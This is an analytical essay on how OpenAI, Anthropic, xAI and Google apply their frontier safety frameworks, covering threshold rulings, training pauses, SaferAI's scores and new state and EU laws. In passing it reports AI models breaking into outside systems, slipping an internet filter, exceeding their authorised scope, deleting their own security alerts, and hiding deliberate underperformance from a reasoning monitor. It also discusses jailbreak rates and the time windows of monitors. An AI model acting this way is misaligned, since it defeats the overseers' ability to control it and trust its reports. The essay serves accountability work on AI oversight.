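| Unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed the tacit-knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. This is a sensible precaution, since a jailbreak might recover an answer the model declined to give. But a model that refused every question would score 100%, so a rising score may reflect better safety training instead of greater ability. OpenAI attributes most of the large jumps to this. It also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are saturated, meaning they no longer distinguish between strong models.

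Both companies made precautionary ratings a standing practice. They put safeguards in place earlier than if they had waited for proof, which is the purpose of such a rating. But each decision was also fairly easy, because the company had protections ready and could release its product on schedule. Astra put OpenAI in a harder position, because the next level up required the company to halt development.

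### Astra: the finding of 7 August

On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of evaluations and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day without naming who had made the finding. It then tightened controls on the model, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements.

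Under version 2 of its framework, OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold. It must apply extra safeguards during development when it forecasts that a model will reach the Critical threshold, but it must halt development only when a model has reached it.

OpenAI arguably did more than the text required when it paused work on 7 August, because "cannot rule out" is weaker than a forecast. The halt rule did not yet apply, since OpenAI had not determined that Astra was Critical. This leaves a gap in the rule, because the company decides when the evidence is firm enough for a determination. Until then, it can continue any work that meets its interim controls.

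In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not done so when Astra reached that level. Axios reported that most of the document dated back to 2023. The omission was not a breach, because OpenAI had described the update as an expectation. But without the update, the framework's examples of safeguards and its list of security controls were still written for the High level, so outsiders had no dated Critical standard against which to compare what OpenAI built in August.

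### What caused the two-week pause

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned frontier run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) described this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns, and noted that the company's framework committed it to a pause at the Critical level. A reader could easily conclude that the threshold had caused the pause.

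The chronology suggests that the finding about Astra on 7 August did not cause OpenAI's pause in training. In August OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the break-in at Hugging Face by its agents in July and the early evidence about Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September OpenAI wrote that it had paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks "after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident" to harden its infrastructure. In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it introduced the strict new controls on training after the incident, and that the finding about Astra came "soon after" that. OpenAI gave no start date for the pause in either post. If the pause began in July, the finding cannot have caused it.

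OpenAI still ran smaller-scale training and evaluations during the pause, partly to test whether its safeguards worked. A significant number of Astra workloads stayed paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, and staff moved safety and alignment work first.

The replacement controls use detectors that read the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces and flag anything suspicious for slower automated investigation. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. A real problem could therefore continue for about an hour after the system surfaces it. Astra needed 12 hours or more for its hardest known attacks, but an agent could do plenty of damage with simpler attacks in an hour.

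OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting the new requirements in place. Four days later it rated Astra Critical. By the time the rule requiring a halt formally applied, the company could argue that it had already specified adequate safeguards and had nothing left to stop. This sequence fits the framework's wording, but a reader would expect a company to find the danger, stop, publish the safeguards it needs and only then resume.

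### The evidence for Critical

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks, was weak evidence. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and broke in using a different one recalled from its training. On OpenAI's newer set of flaws, disclosed after Astra's training data ended, its success rate was 31.5%. The rate for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI rated only High later that month, was 5.5%.

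OpenAI's experts also gave Astra a goal, source code and standard research tools, and asked it to break into a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra broke through the browser's defences after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official version, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. Astra took full control of the hardened operating system within 12 hours.

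Irregular, an outside security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. OpenAI's previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Astra's attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The first route to Critical requires a model to defeat "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular's results show Astra defeating a wide range of targets but not the hardest ones, and OpenAI's own results show it defeating only two hardened targets, not "many". A company that wanted to keep Astra at High could have cited Irregular's results, so OpenAI deserves credit for reading the evidence cautiously.

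Outsiders had to take most of OpenAI's account on trust. The company withheld the product names and attack details while the vendors fixed the flaws. That was responsible, but it meant nobody outside the company could reproduce the most important result when OpenAI announced it.

### From the designation to release

OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it releases a Critical model. Its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation on Astra, and OpenAI's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. Only a summary of the internal report they relied on is public.

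The evidence on misuse was fairly strong. Without its outer filters, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak attempts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Half the prompts came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to train the model. Four outside testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with attacks, and the company says it addressed them.

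The evidence on a misaligned model was more mixed. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks and planted tempting but forbidden targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

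Astra was also better at hiding what it was doing. When OpenAI told it to give deliberately wrong answers to questions about dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of them, compared with nearly all of those from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if the model attempted it.

Version 2 covers this situation by requiring that, if a High or Critical model is found able to undermine its safeguards, the case for those safeguards hold up despite that ability. OpenAI has publicly answered that Astra seldom misbehaves unless told to, and that monitors do better in some tests when they also see its actions, including one test in which they caught every attack on a planted target. This argument is reasonable but relies heavily on the model's good behaviour in tests. Outsiders cannot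 tell whether the internal report makes a stronger case. The finding also weakens OpenAI's negative results, such as its conclusion that Astra is below High in AI self-improvement, because a model that can hide its ability could get a low score on purpose.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, describing it as the most capable model it had broadly deployed. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release after finding that it met the Critical threshold. OpenAI gave the strongest cyber capabilities first to a small group of testers and planned wider access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security defenders. This fits version 2, which accepts restricting a model to trustworthy users as one kind of safeguard. With ordinary access, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, and with Daybreak Blue it completed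 92%. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on how well OpenAI vets defenders and protects their accounts.

Ordinary users could directly observe some of the safeguards, including their errors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

The release came 27 days after the first finding. OpenAI may have moved this quickly because it had been strengthening its cyber safeguards since February, when it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity. It may also have set the Critical standard at a level it could reach in a month. The published evidence fits both explanations, and publishing the standard in advance would have helped to distinguish them.

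### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic never announced crossing its threshold for AI research, but the threshold changed as its models approached it. In February 2026 the threshold was AI R&D-4, defined as the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but acknowledged that it was hard to be sure.

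Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 was a sensible way to handle doubt about whether the model had crossed the threshold, because readers could see an assessment of the danger without having to accept the company's judgement about the threshold. However, the report was not the documented case about misalignment that a crossing would have required.

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The threshold was now a doubling of the overall rate of AI progress, and by July it also covered a model that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost. Both conditions are far more demanding than automating entry-level work. In September 2026, Anthropic found no sustained doubling.

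The September finding therefore doesn't answer the question that Anthropic had found hard in February. A model could do everything a junior researcher does without doubling the pace of the field, for instance if chip supply limited progress. Anthropic may be right that runaway acceleration is the greater danger. But a reader who sees "not crossed" in both months could easily think the company had become more confident in its answer to the same question.

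Outsiders could confirm very little of Anthropic's February and September findings, because the first rested partly on judgement and the second on internal records of how fast research was moving. Because Anthropic found that no model had crossed the relevant threshold, its policy did not automatically require an outside review.

### Halts that no capability threshold caused

According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI's next pause came after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to OpenAI's agents probing US government websites during the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI paused in response to its models' behavior. It had not announced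 that any of them had reached a new level of ability.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests measured the model's behaviour, so this was a failure of alignment, but the framework could still have been the reason for the decision. If GPT-6.1 Astra was Critical like its predecessor, OpenAI needed adequate safeguards against misalignment before releasing it, and it would have been hard to show that the safeguards were adequate for a model that exceeded its instructions. OpenAI said it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which could refer to either the framework or its newer internal rules.

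The July incident had already exposed the same weakness in the thresholds. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that played a key role in the attack on Hugging Face, was rated High, so under version 2 OpenAI could train and test it without the safeguards it requires for a Critical model. At High, version 2 calls for safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether that covers an evaluation. (The related complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex also concerned the safeguards against misalignment that a High rating requires.)

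OpenAI had already warned, in its description of High cyber risk, that a model able to bypass sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. But it left the ability to act alone over long periods and the tendency to undermine safeguards as "research categories", which can lead to extra safeguards or reports but have no threshold at which development must halt.

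A rough calculation shows why both ability and behaviour matter. The chance that a model breaks out in a given run is approximately

chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds if it tries.

GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of the tests with planted targets. It succeeded in one of the 22 challenges in Sandbox Bench, which are based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2.5%. Astra succeeded in ten challenges, so it would be equally dangerous if it tried only 5.6% of the time. These numbers come from two unrelated tests under artificial conditions, so they can't be used to predict how often either model would escape. But they show that a model that succeeds ten times as often has to try a tenth as often to keep the risk the same. A threshold based only on ability would rank Astra as more dangerous than Sol, while a test based only on behaviour would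 rank it as safer.

Capability thresholds can lead a company to act before harm occurs, whereas a rule based on incidents takes effect only after something has gone wrong. OpenAI's finding on 7 August led it to pause work before Astra had caused any known harm. But OpenAI's thresholds were designed mainly around what people might do with a model, and the events that stopped its work in 2026 mostly concerned what models did inside the company. A simple rule could cover such events. For example, a company could promise to stop any run in which a model reaches an outside system without permission, and to publish the conditions for restarting it. The owner of the affected system might then be able to confirm at least that the incident had happened.

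Anthropic was more confident. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that the company believed its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require such a pause. Yet Anthropic had disclosed evidence that its models had breached real-world systems during evaluations, and none of the thresholds in its policy was written to detect such breaches.

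| Case | Evidence | Decision-maker | Required control | Action taken | What outsiders could confirm at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Could not rule out significant help with weapons | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | ASL-3 safeguards and security | Released under ASL-3, after narrowing the security standard | The change in wording and some safeguards on use; not the security |
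| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | No definitive proof of help to novices | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | High safeguards and security | Released with High safeguards | The rating and some refusals; not the security |
| Astra, 7 August 2026 | Could not rule out Critical after a few days of tests | Not named | Extra safeguards during development, if Critical is forecast | Paused work that did not meet new controls | The announcement only |
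| Astra, 1–3 September 2026 | Attacks on a hardened browser and operating system; wider results from Irregular | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Halt until safeguards are specified; sufficient safeguards for development and release | Large run already restarted; broad release, with the strongest cyber capabilities restricted | Published scores and limits on access; not the key attacks or the full safeguards report |
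| Anthropic's research threshold, February and September 2026 | Subjective assessments, then no sustained doubling | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None, because Anthropic found no crossing | Sabotage report in February | The report and the changes in wording; not the rate of internal progress |
| OpenAI's pause, September 2026 | An agent got past an internet filter | Not named | No capability threshold involved | Paused work with tools on the most capable models | OpenAI's account, with conflicting press reports of the cause |
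| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Not named | Possibly the framework's safeguards against misalignment | Shelved the October release | That the release did not go ahead; not the test results |

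## What published documents show, and the laws behind them

Most of what outsiders could confirm about those decisions came from documents the companies had published. Someone with no access to the model or the company can still answer some useful questions by reading the framework, its change log, the model's system card and, for Anthropic, the latest Risk Report.

### What a reader can check

Outsiders can most easily check whether a company announced a determination. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, published on 5 February 2026, reports that the company treated the coding model as High in cybersecurity, its first High rating in that category.

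A developer's silence about whether a model has crossed a threshold is much harder to interpret. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Fortune (2026) that the model involved looked Critical on his reading of the framework, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a "plain reading" supported the same conclusion. Although both men could read the definition of Critical, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had assessed the model and found it below the threshold or had not yet assessed it.

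A reader can also compare the date of a determination with the date of release. OpenAI rated Astra Critical two days before releasing it. It announced the Critical rating for GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws, on 5 November, the same day it released the model to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Readers can tell from a launch-day announcement that the company had decided on the rating by then, but not whether it decided early enough for anyone to object.

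Sometimes a company doesn't publish a document for an update. Gallagher describes one such case, from the Midas Project's perspective, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later added that Google had run additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, but only Google knows which model it was using that week.

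Outsiders can check whether safeguards match a rule only if the rule is specific enough for them to recognize a violation. xAI wrote such a rule in August 2025, when it promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Anyone with the two documents could see the conflict and judge this excuse. It was a poor one, because a dishonest model can do more harm when it acts on a computer than when it chats. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. Readers can confirm that this is under the limit, but they can't tell whether xAI made the model more honest or only better at the test.

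Most rules are closer to OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had testers attack the filter that blocks dangerous cyber requests. They found six universal jailbreaks, tricks that worked on every sample request. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI still judged the risk sufficiently minimised, because it also monitors accounts and bans abusers. That judgement may be right, but OpenAI never said how many jailbreaks would have been too many, so readers can't tell whether it follows from the published evidence. The system card also only summarises an internal report, and OpenAI left out details that might help attackers.

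### Why the measurements stay out of reach

Companies report the scores in their own system cards, usually from tests they designed, ran and marked themselves. In one of the tests behind the GPT-5.3-Codex rating, OpenAI put the model into 15 simulated computer networks and gave it 16 attempts at each. It counted a network as passed if at least one attempt succeeded. The model passed 12, or 80%, but that score doesn't distinguish a network where it succeeded once from one where it succeeded all 16 times.

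Suppose that a model succeeds in only 5% of its attempts at a particular network. Its chance of passing is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%.

If one success in several attempts counts as a pass, a model that succeeds half the time will almost certainly pass, but a model that rarely succeeds can pass too. Both get the same "PASS" in the table, although an attacker would much prefer the more reliable model. Counting a single success makes sense when the aim is to avoid missing a dangerous ability, but readers cannot recover the underlying success rates from the result.

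Readers can catch some mistakes in the card only because OpenAI printed the individual results. OpenAI wrote that an older model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had solved a scenario called Leaked Token, but the table shows that GPT-5.2-Codex solved it. The published pass rates match the table, so the sentence is probably wrong. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.2 Thinking a pass rate of 47%, or seven passes out of 15, although the table has no result for that model in four of the scenarios. On the 11 with results, the rate is 64%. Neither discrepancy affects the High rating.

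Other flaws would not be visible in the published documents. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file, used it to delete the security alerts it had set off, and then finished the task. OpenAI fixed the oversight and reported it. If its staff had missed the shortcut, the system card would have shown an ordinary pass. An outsider would need the records of what the model did to find such errors.

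Companies also have reasons to interpret ambiguous results as evidence that a model lacks a relevant capability. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. Outsiders could not confirm this from a system card, because the wording can be the same whether the judgement was fair or too lenient.

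### Comparing versions

Change logs help readers check whether a company is still making the promise it made last year. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared successive versions of two companies' frameworks and found that both companies had weakened their wording without a clear justification.

Between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind removed an example figure, a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress, from its AI research threshold. It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks as grounds for deployment. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" throughout its commitments. For instance, it had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, and later wrote that it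 "may" do so. It also dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards.

A company that weakens the wording of its framework may not have weakened its practice. It may have simplified the document while improving its procedures, or found that the old promise was a bad one. Readers can judge this only if the company gives its reasons. Anthropic did so at length for version 3.0 of its policy, so people could debate whether the reasons were good.

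### SaferAI's scores

The same study is the most detailed attempt so far to grade the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored 12 companies against 65 criteria. The criteria come from the risk management scheme by Campos and colleagues and cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the company.

A score of 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention the practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well, and 100% means there is almost no room for improvement. Wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more reviewed every score for consistency. They published the quotations and reasoning behind each score.

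| Company | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
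| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The companies scored poorly on thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got 50% for thresholds described in words, but eight of the 12 companies got 10% or less for thresholds with numbers. None stated its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. Nine scored zero on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and the other three scored 10% or less.

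Scores for controls varied more. Amazon scored 74% on security, partly because it named its encryption standards, while xAI and Naver scored zero. No company scored above 40% on safeguards against misuse, and none set a measurable target for them, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top score of 50% on halting work when controls fall short.

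Only Anthropic scored well on having a senior risk officer, with 75%, though the researchers could not tell whether the officer was supposed to make decisions or challenge them. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. More companies mentioned outside review, and G42 scored 90% for promising an external audit every year. Anthropic scored 75% on outside review, though its reviewers were to check only whether it had followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. All 12 companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report.

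The "peer ceiling" in the last row is the score of an imaginary framework that copies the best existing clause on every criterion. It is 54%, three times the median, which Stelling and colleagues take as evidence that companies could do much better without inventing anything. They think the low governance scores probably reflect a failure to adopt the risk committees and auditors that other industries have had for decades, whereas nobody may yet know how to do risk analysis for AI well.

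The ceiling shows that companies can write such clauses, but keeping them is harder. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belongs to a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI or Meta. A company whose models are far from any threshold can promise a great deal because it is unlikely to have to act on those promises soon.

The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. It scores what companies promise in one document, not what they do. xAI, for example, received credit for a commitment to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A company also gets credit for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to be useful. Small differences in score mean little, because if all 65 criteria counted equally, raising three of OpenAI's scores from 50% to 75% would put it ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI also helped G42, which came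 third, write its framework. Several of the researchers helped write the scheme behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures how far a framework is from SaferAI's own idea of good practice.

The scores are also out of date, so the table is best read as a record of 2025. Anthropic's scores are based on version 2.2, which still contained the promise to pause, and the company replaced that version in February 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta have since issued new versions too.

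The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, grades companies more broadly. Its AI Safety Index uses 33 indicators in six domains and covers more than the frameworks, including safety research and model cards. The index rates Google DeepMind above Meta, while SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead because Meta's framework was more explicit about threats and about monitoring released models. Both results can be right, since a company can do good safety work and write a vague framework. SaferAI's approach is more useful for holding a company to its commitments, but the index probably gives a better idea of how seriously a company takes safety. Neither can establish whether a reported test score is correct.

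### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In early 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework with GPT-5.3-Codex. The case relied almost entirely on published documents, and it shows how much an outsider can establish from them.

The disputed rule is in a table in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. In one column, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High in cybersecurity, with no further condition. In the neighbouring column, which describes the dangers, OpenAI puts the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" before the risk that a model bypasses its containment and monitoring. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction.

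The Midas Project argued that the High rating triggered the safeguards and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the model had been through its full testing and governance process and had not shown long-range autonomy, so the safeguards were not required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It had made the same argument in a system card note, which said that OpenAI had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities.

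OpenAI's reading has some support. The safeguards against misalignment are presumably meant for a model that bypasses its controls, and OpenAI mentions autonomy when it describes that danger. Another table in the framework calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area. That entry would be partly redundant if every model rated High in cybersecurity needed such safeguards anyway, though it would still add a requirement for biology and AI research, where the main table has none.

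The plain text favours the critics, because OpenAI wrote conditions such as "for external deployment" and "for large-scale internal deployment" into the safeguards column but did not write one about autonomy. Calvin wrote on X that the criteria did not look ambiguous to him, and Gallagher reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reached the same conclusion. Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI could have amended it before the release instead of explaining it in an accompanying note.

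OpenAI also weakened its position by applying opposite standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that rating out. For autonomy, it wrote in its card that it did not yet have evidence of the ability. It also admitted that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had to use substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. Elsewhere in the card, it described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". An improvement does not necessarily mean the model crossed the threshold, but if OpenAI had applied its cautious standard to both abilities, it would have struggled to avoid the safeguards even on its own reading of the clause.

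There was little dispute about the safeguards. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only after the fact, and it conceded that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. The documents therefore show that OpenAI had made the determination, when it had announced it, and that its monitoring fell short of what the stricter reading required. They do not settle whether internal use counted as "large-scale", but the monitoring covered all internal use of OpenAI's coding tool through its standard software, which suggests that this use was considerable.

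No public ruling followed in the months after the complaint. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Gallagher, writing after 20 March, mentioned no decision and complained that no independent body exists to settle such disputes before a model is released. OpenAI promised to clarify the clause in a future version, but version 2 was apparently still current in early December.

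### From a voluntary text to a legal duty

The complaint mattered more than earlier ones because California had just made frameworks enforceable. The state's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and avoid misleading statements about their compliance. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it involves an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

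New York's RAISE Act also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so no company could have broken it by December 2026. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, her office announced fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

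The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a developer can show that it meets them by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that satisfies the Code's criteria. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

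| Rule | What the public sees | What the government sees | Does weakening the framework avoid liability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | The framework, later changes with reasons, and a report on each new frontier model | Also incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Largely, for later conduct |
| RAISE Act, New York | The framework | Also reports of safety incidents, within 72 hours | Probably much as in California |
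| EU Code of Practice | At most summaries, unless the company publishes more | The full framework and model reports; on demand, documents and access to the model | Not if the new text falls below the Code's criteria |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing the company or government chooses to withhold | The model, up to 30 days before release, if the company agrees | There is no liability to avoid |

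The two state laws mainly require a company to act consistently with what it says. Johnston described the minimum requirement under SB 53 as adopting a voluntary plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and changing it as needed. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't have to show that the new version is as safe as the old one. If OpenAI had added its condition about autonomy to the framework the day before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the Midas Project would have had little legal basis for its complaint. But a company can't cure a past violation by changing the text afterwards, which is another reason to keep dated copies.

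Vague wording offers similar protection. Stelling and colleagues point out that it remains legally unclear what counts as violating a framework. A prosecutor could probably prove that a company had missed a promised deadline, but would find it much harder to prove that the company had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The law may even encourage vagueness, since each precise promise gives the state something to enforce.

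The fines are also small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine equals about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, about Anthropic's rate in early 2026 according to Gallagher. If delaying a model by a week costs more than that, the fine alone gives the company no financial reason to wait, though the publicity might. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

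Europe's approach looks stronger on paper because it limits how far a company can lower its own standard and lets officials investigate beyond the documents. Its weakness is that the public sees less. A European official may learn that a test was badly run while outside researchers have only a summary. A company may also decline to sign the Code and try to satisfy the Act another way.

Critics of the state laws want minimum standards that companies do not write themselves. Gallagher compares the present system unfavourably with financial accounting in the United States, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. An auditor who checked companies only against their own frameworks would not solve the problem, on this view, because an auditor can certify perfect compliance with an empty promise. (States that legislate for audits still have to decide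 what the auditor should audit against.)

The policy writer Dean Ball has defended SB 53's light touch, arguing that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to settle on the best standards. Gallagher also doubts that legislators should write technical rules, but he and Ball disagree about whether any body outside the companies knows enough to write them yet. On some matters, regulators probably do. They don't need to know how to measure a biological threat to require a company to state a risk tolerance or publish the reasons for a determination.

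OpenAI now wants some further regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that the company had asked California to add rules to SB 53.

### Writing a separate document for the law

A company can also limit its legal exposure by writing one framework for the regulator and another for itself. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (28 May 2026) for SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers risk assessment, security, reporting and incident response. OpenAI says the new document applies "relevant parts" of the older Preparedness Framework to specific legal duties, and that the older one includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

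The governance document has a stricter harm threshold, which matches California's definition of a catastrophe and is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework. But the promise to halt development of a Critical model appears only in the Preparedness Framework, while the governance document only provides for withholding a release. If a court decided that SB 53 binds a company only to the document it wrote to comply with the law, OpenAI could break its promise to halt development without breaking the law. Nobody has tested this, and a court might decide that a company which calls the older framework its "foundation" has to follow that too.

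Anthropic made the same separation earlier. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher calls the new document significantly thinner, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. Gallagher is a critic, but SaferAI also found the scaling policy more comprehensive and chose to score it for that reason. Two months later, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause from the scaling policy, which, on this account, the law did not cover.

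There is a reasonable argument for having two documents. If a company risks a fine for every promise, its lawyers will remove the ambitious ones, but the company can still make them in a voluntary policy. The public may get better promises as a result. However, only the company's reputation backs those promises, which is the situation SB 53 was supposed to change. A simple improvement would be for each company to mark which of its commitments it considers legally binding, so that readers would know what they were relying on.

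### A threshold nobody outside can read

The US federal government's system reverses what outsiders can and cannot see. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the testing framework by the start of August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

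Companies publish the thresholds in their frameworks, but readers have to trust the companies' measurements. Officials running the federal tests may be able to check the measurements, but the public cannot see the threshold they use. Neither the companies nor the government must release the results or disclose who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted Astra for review and called the process "productive", but the public does not know what standard the government applied or whether Astra met it.

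It is reasonable to keep the test material secret, because government testers may use classified knowledge of weapons and a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to answer them badly. These reasons don't justify withholding the level of ability that would worry the government or the action it would then request. OpenAI, for example, publishes its definition of Critical without revealing its tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, has asked the White House to release the framework, arguing that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law.

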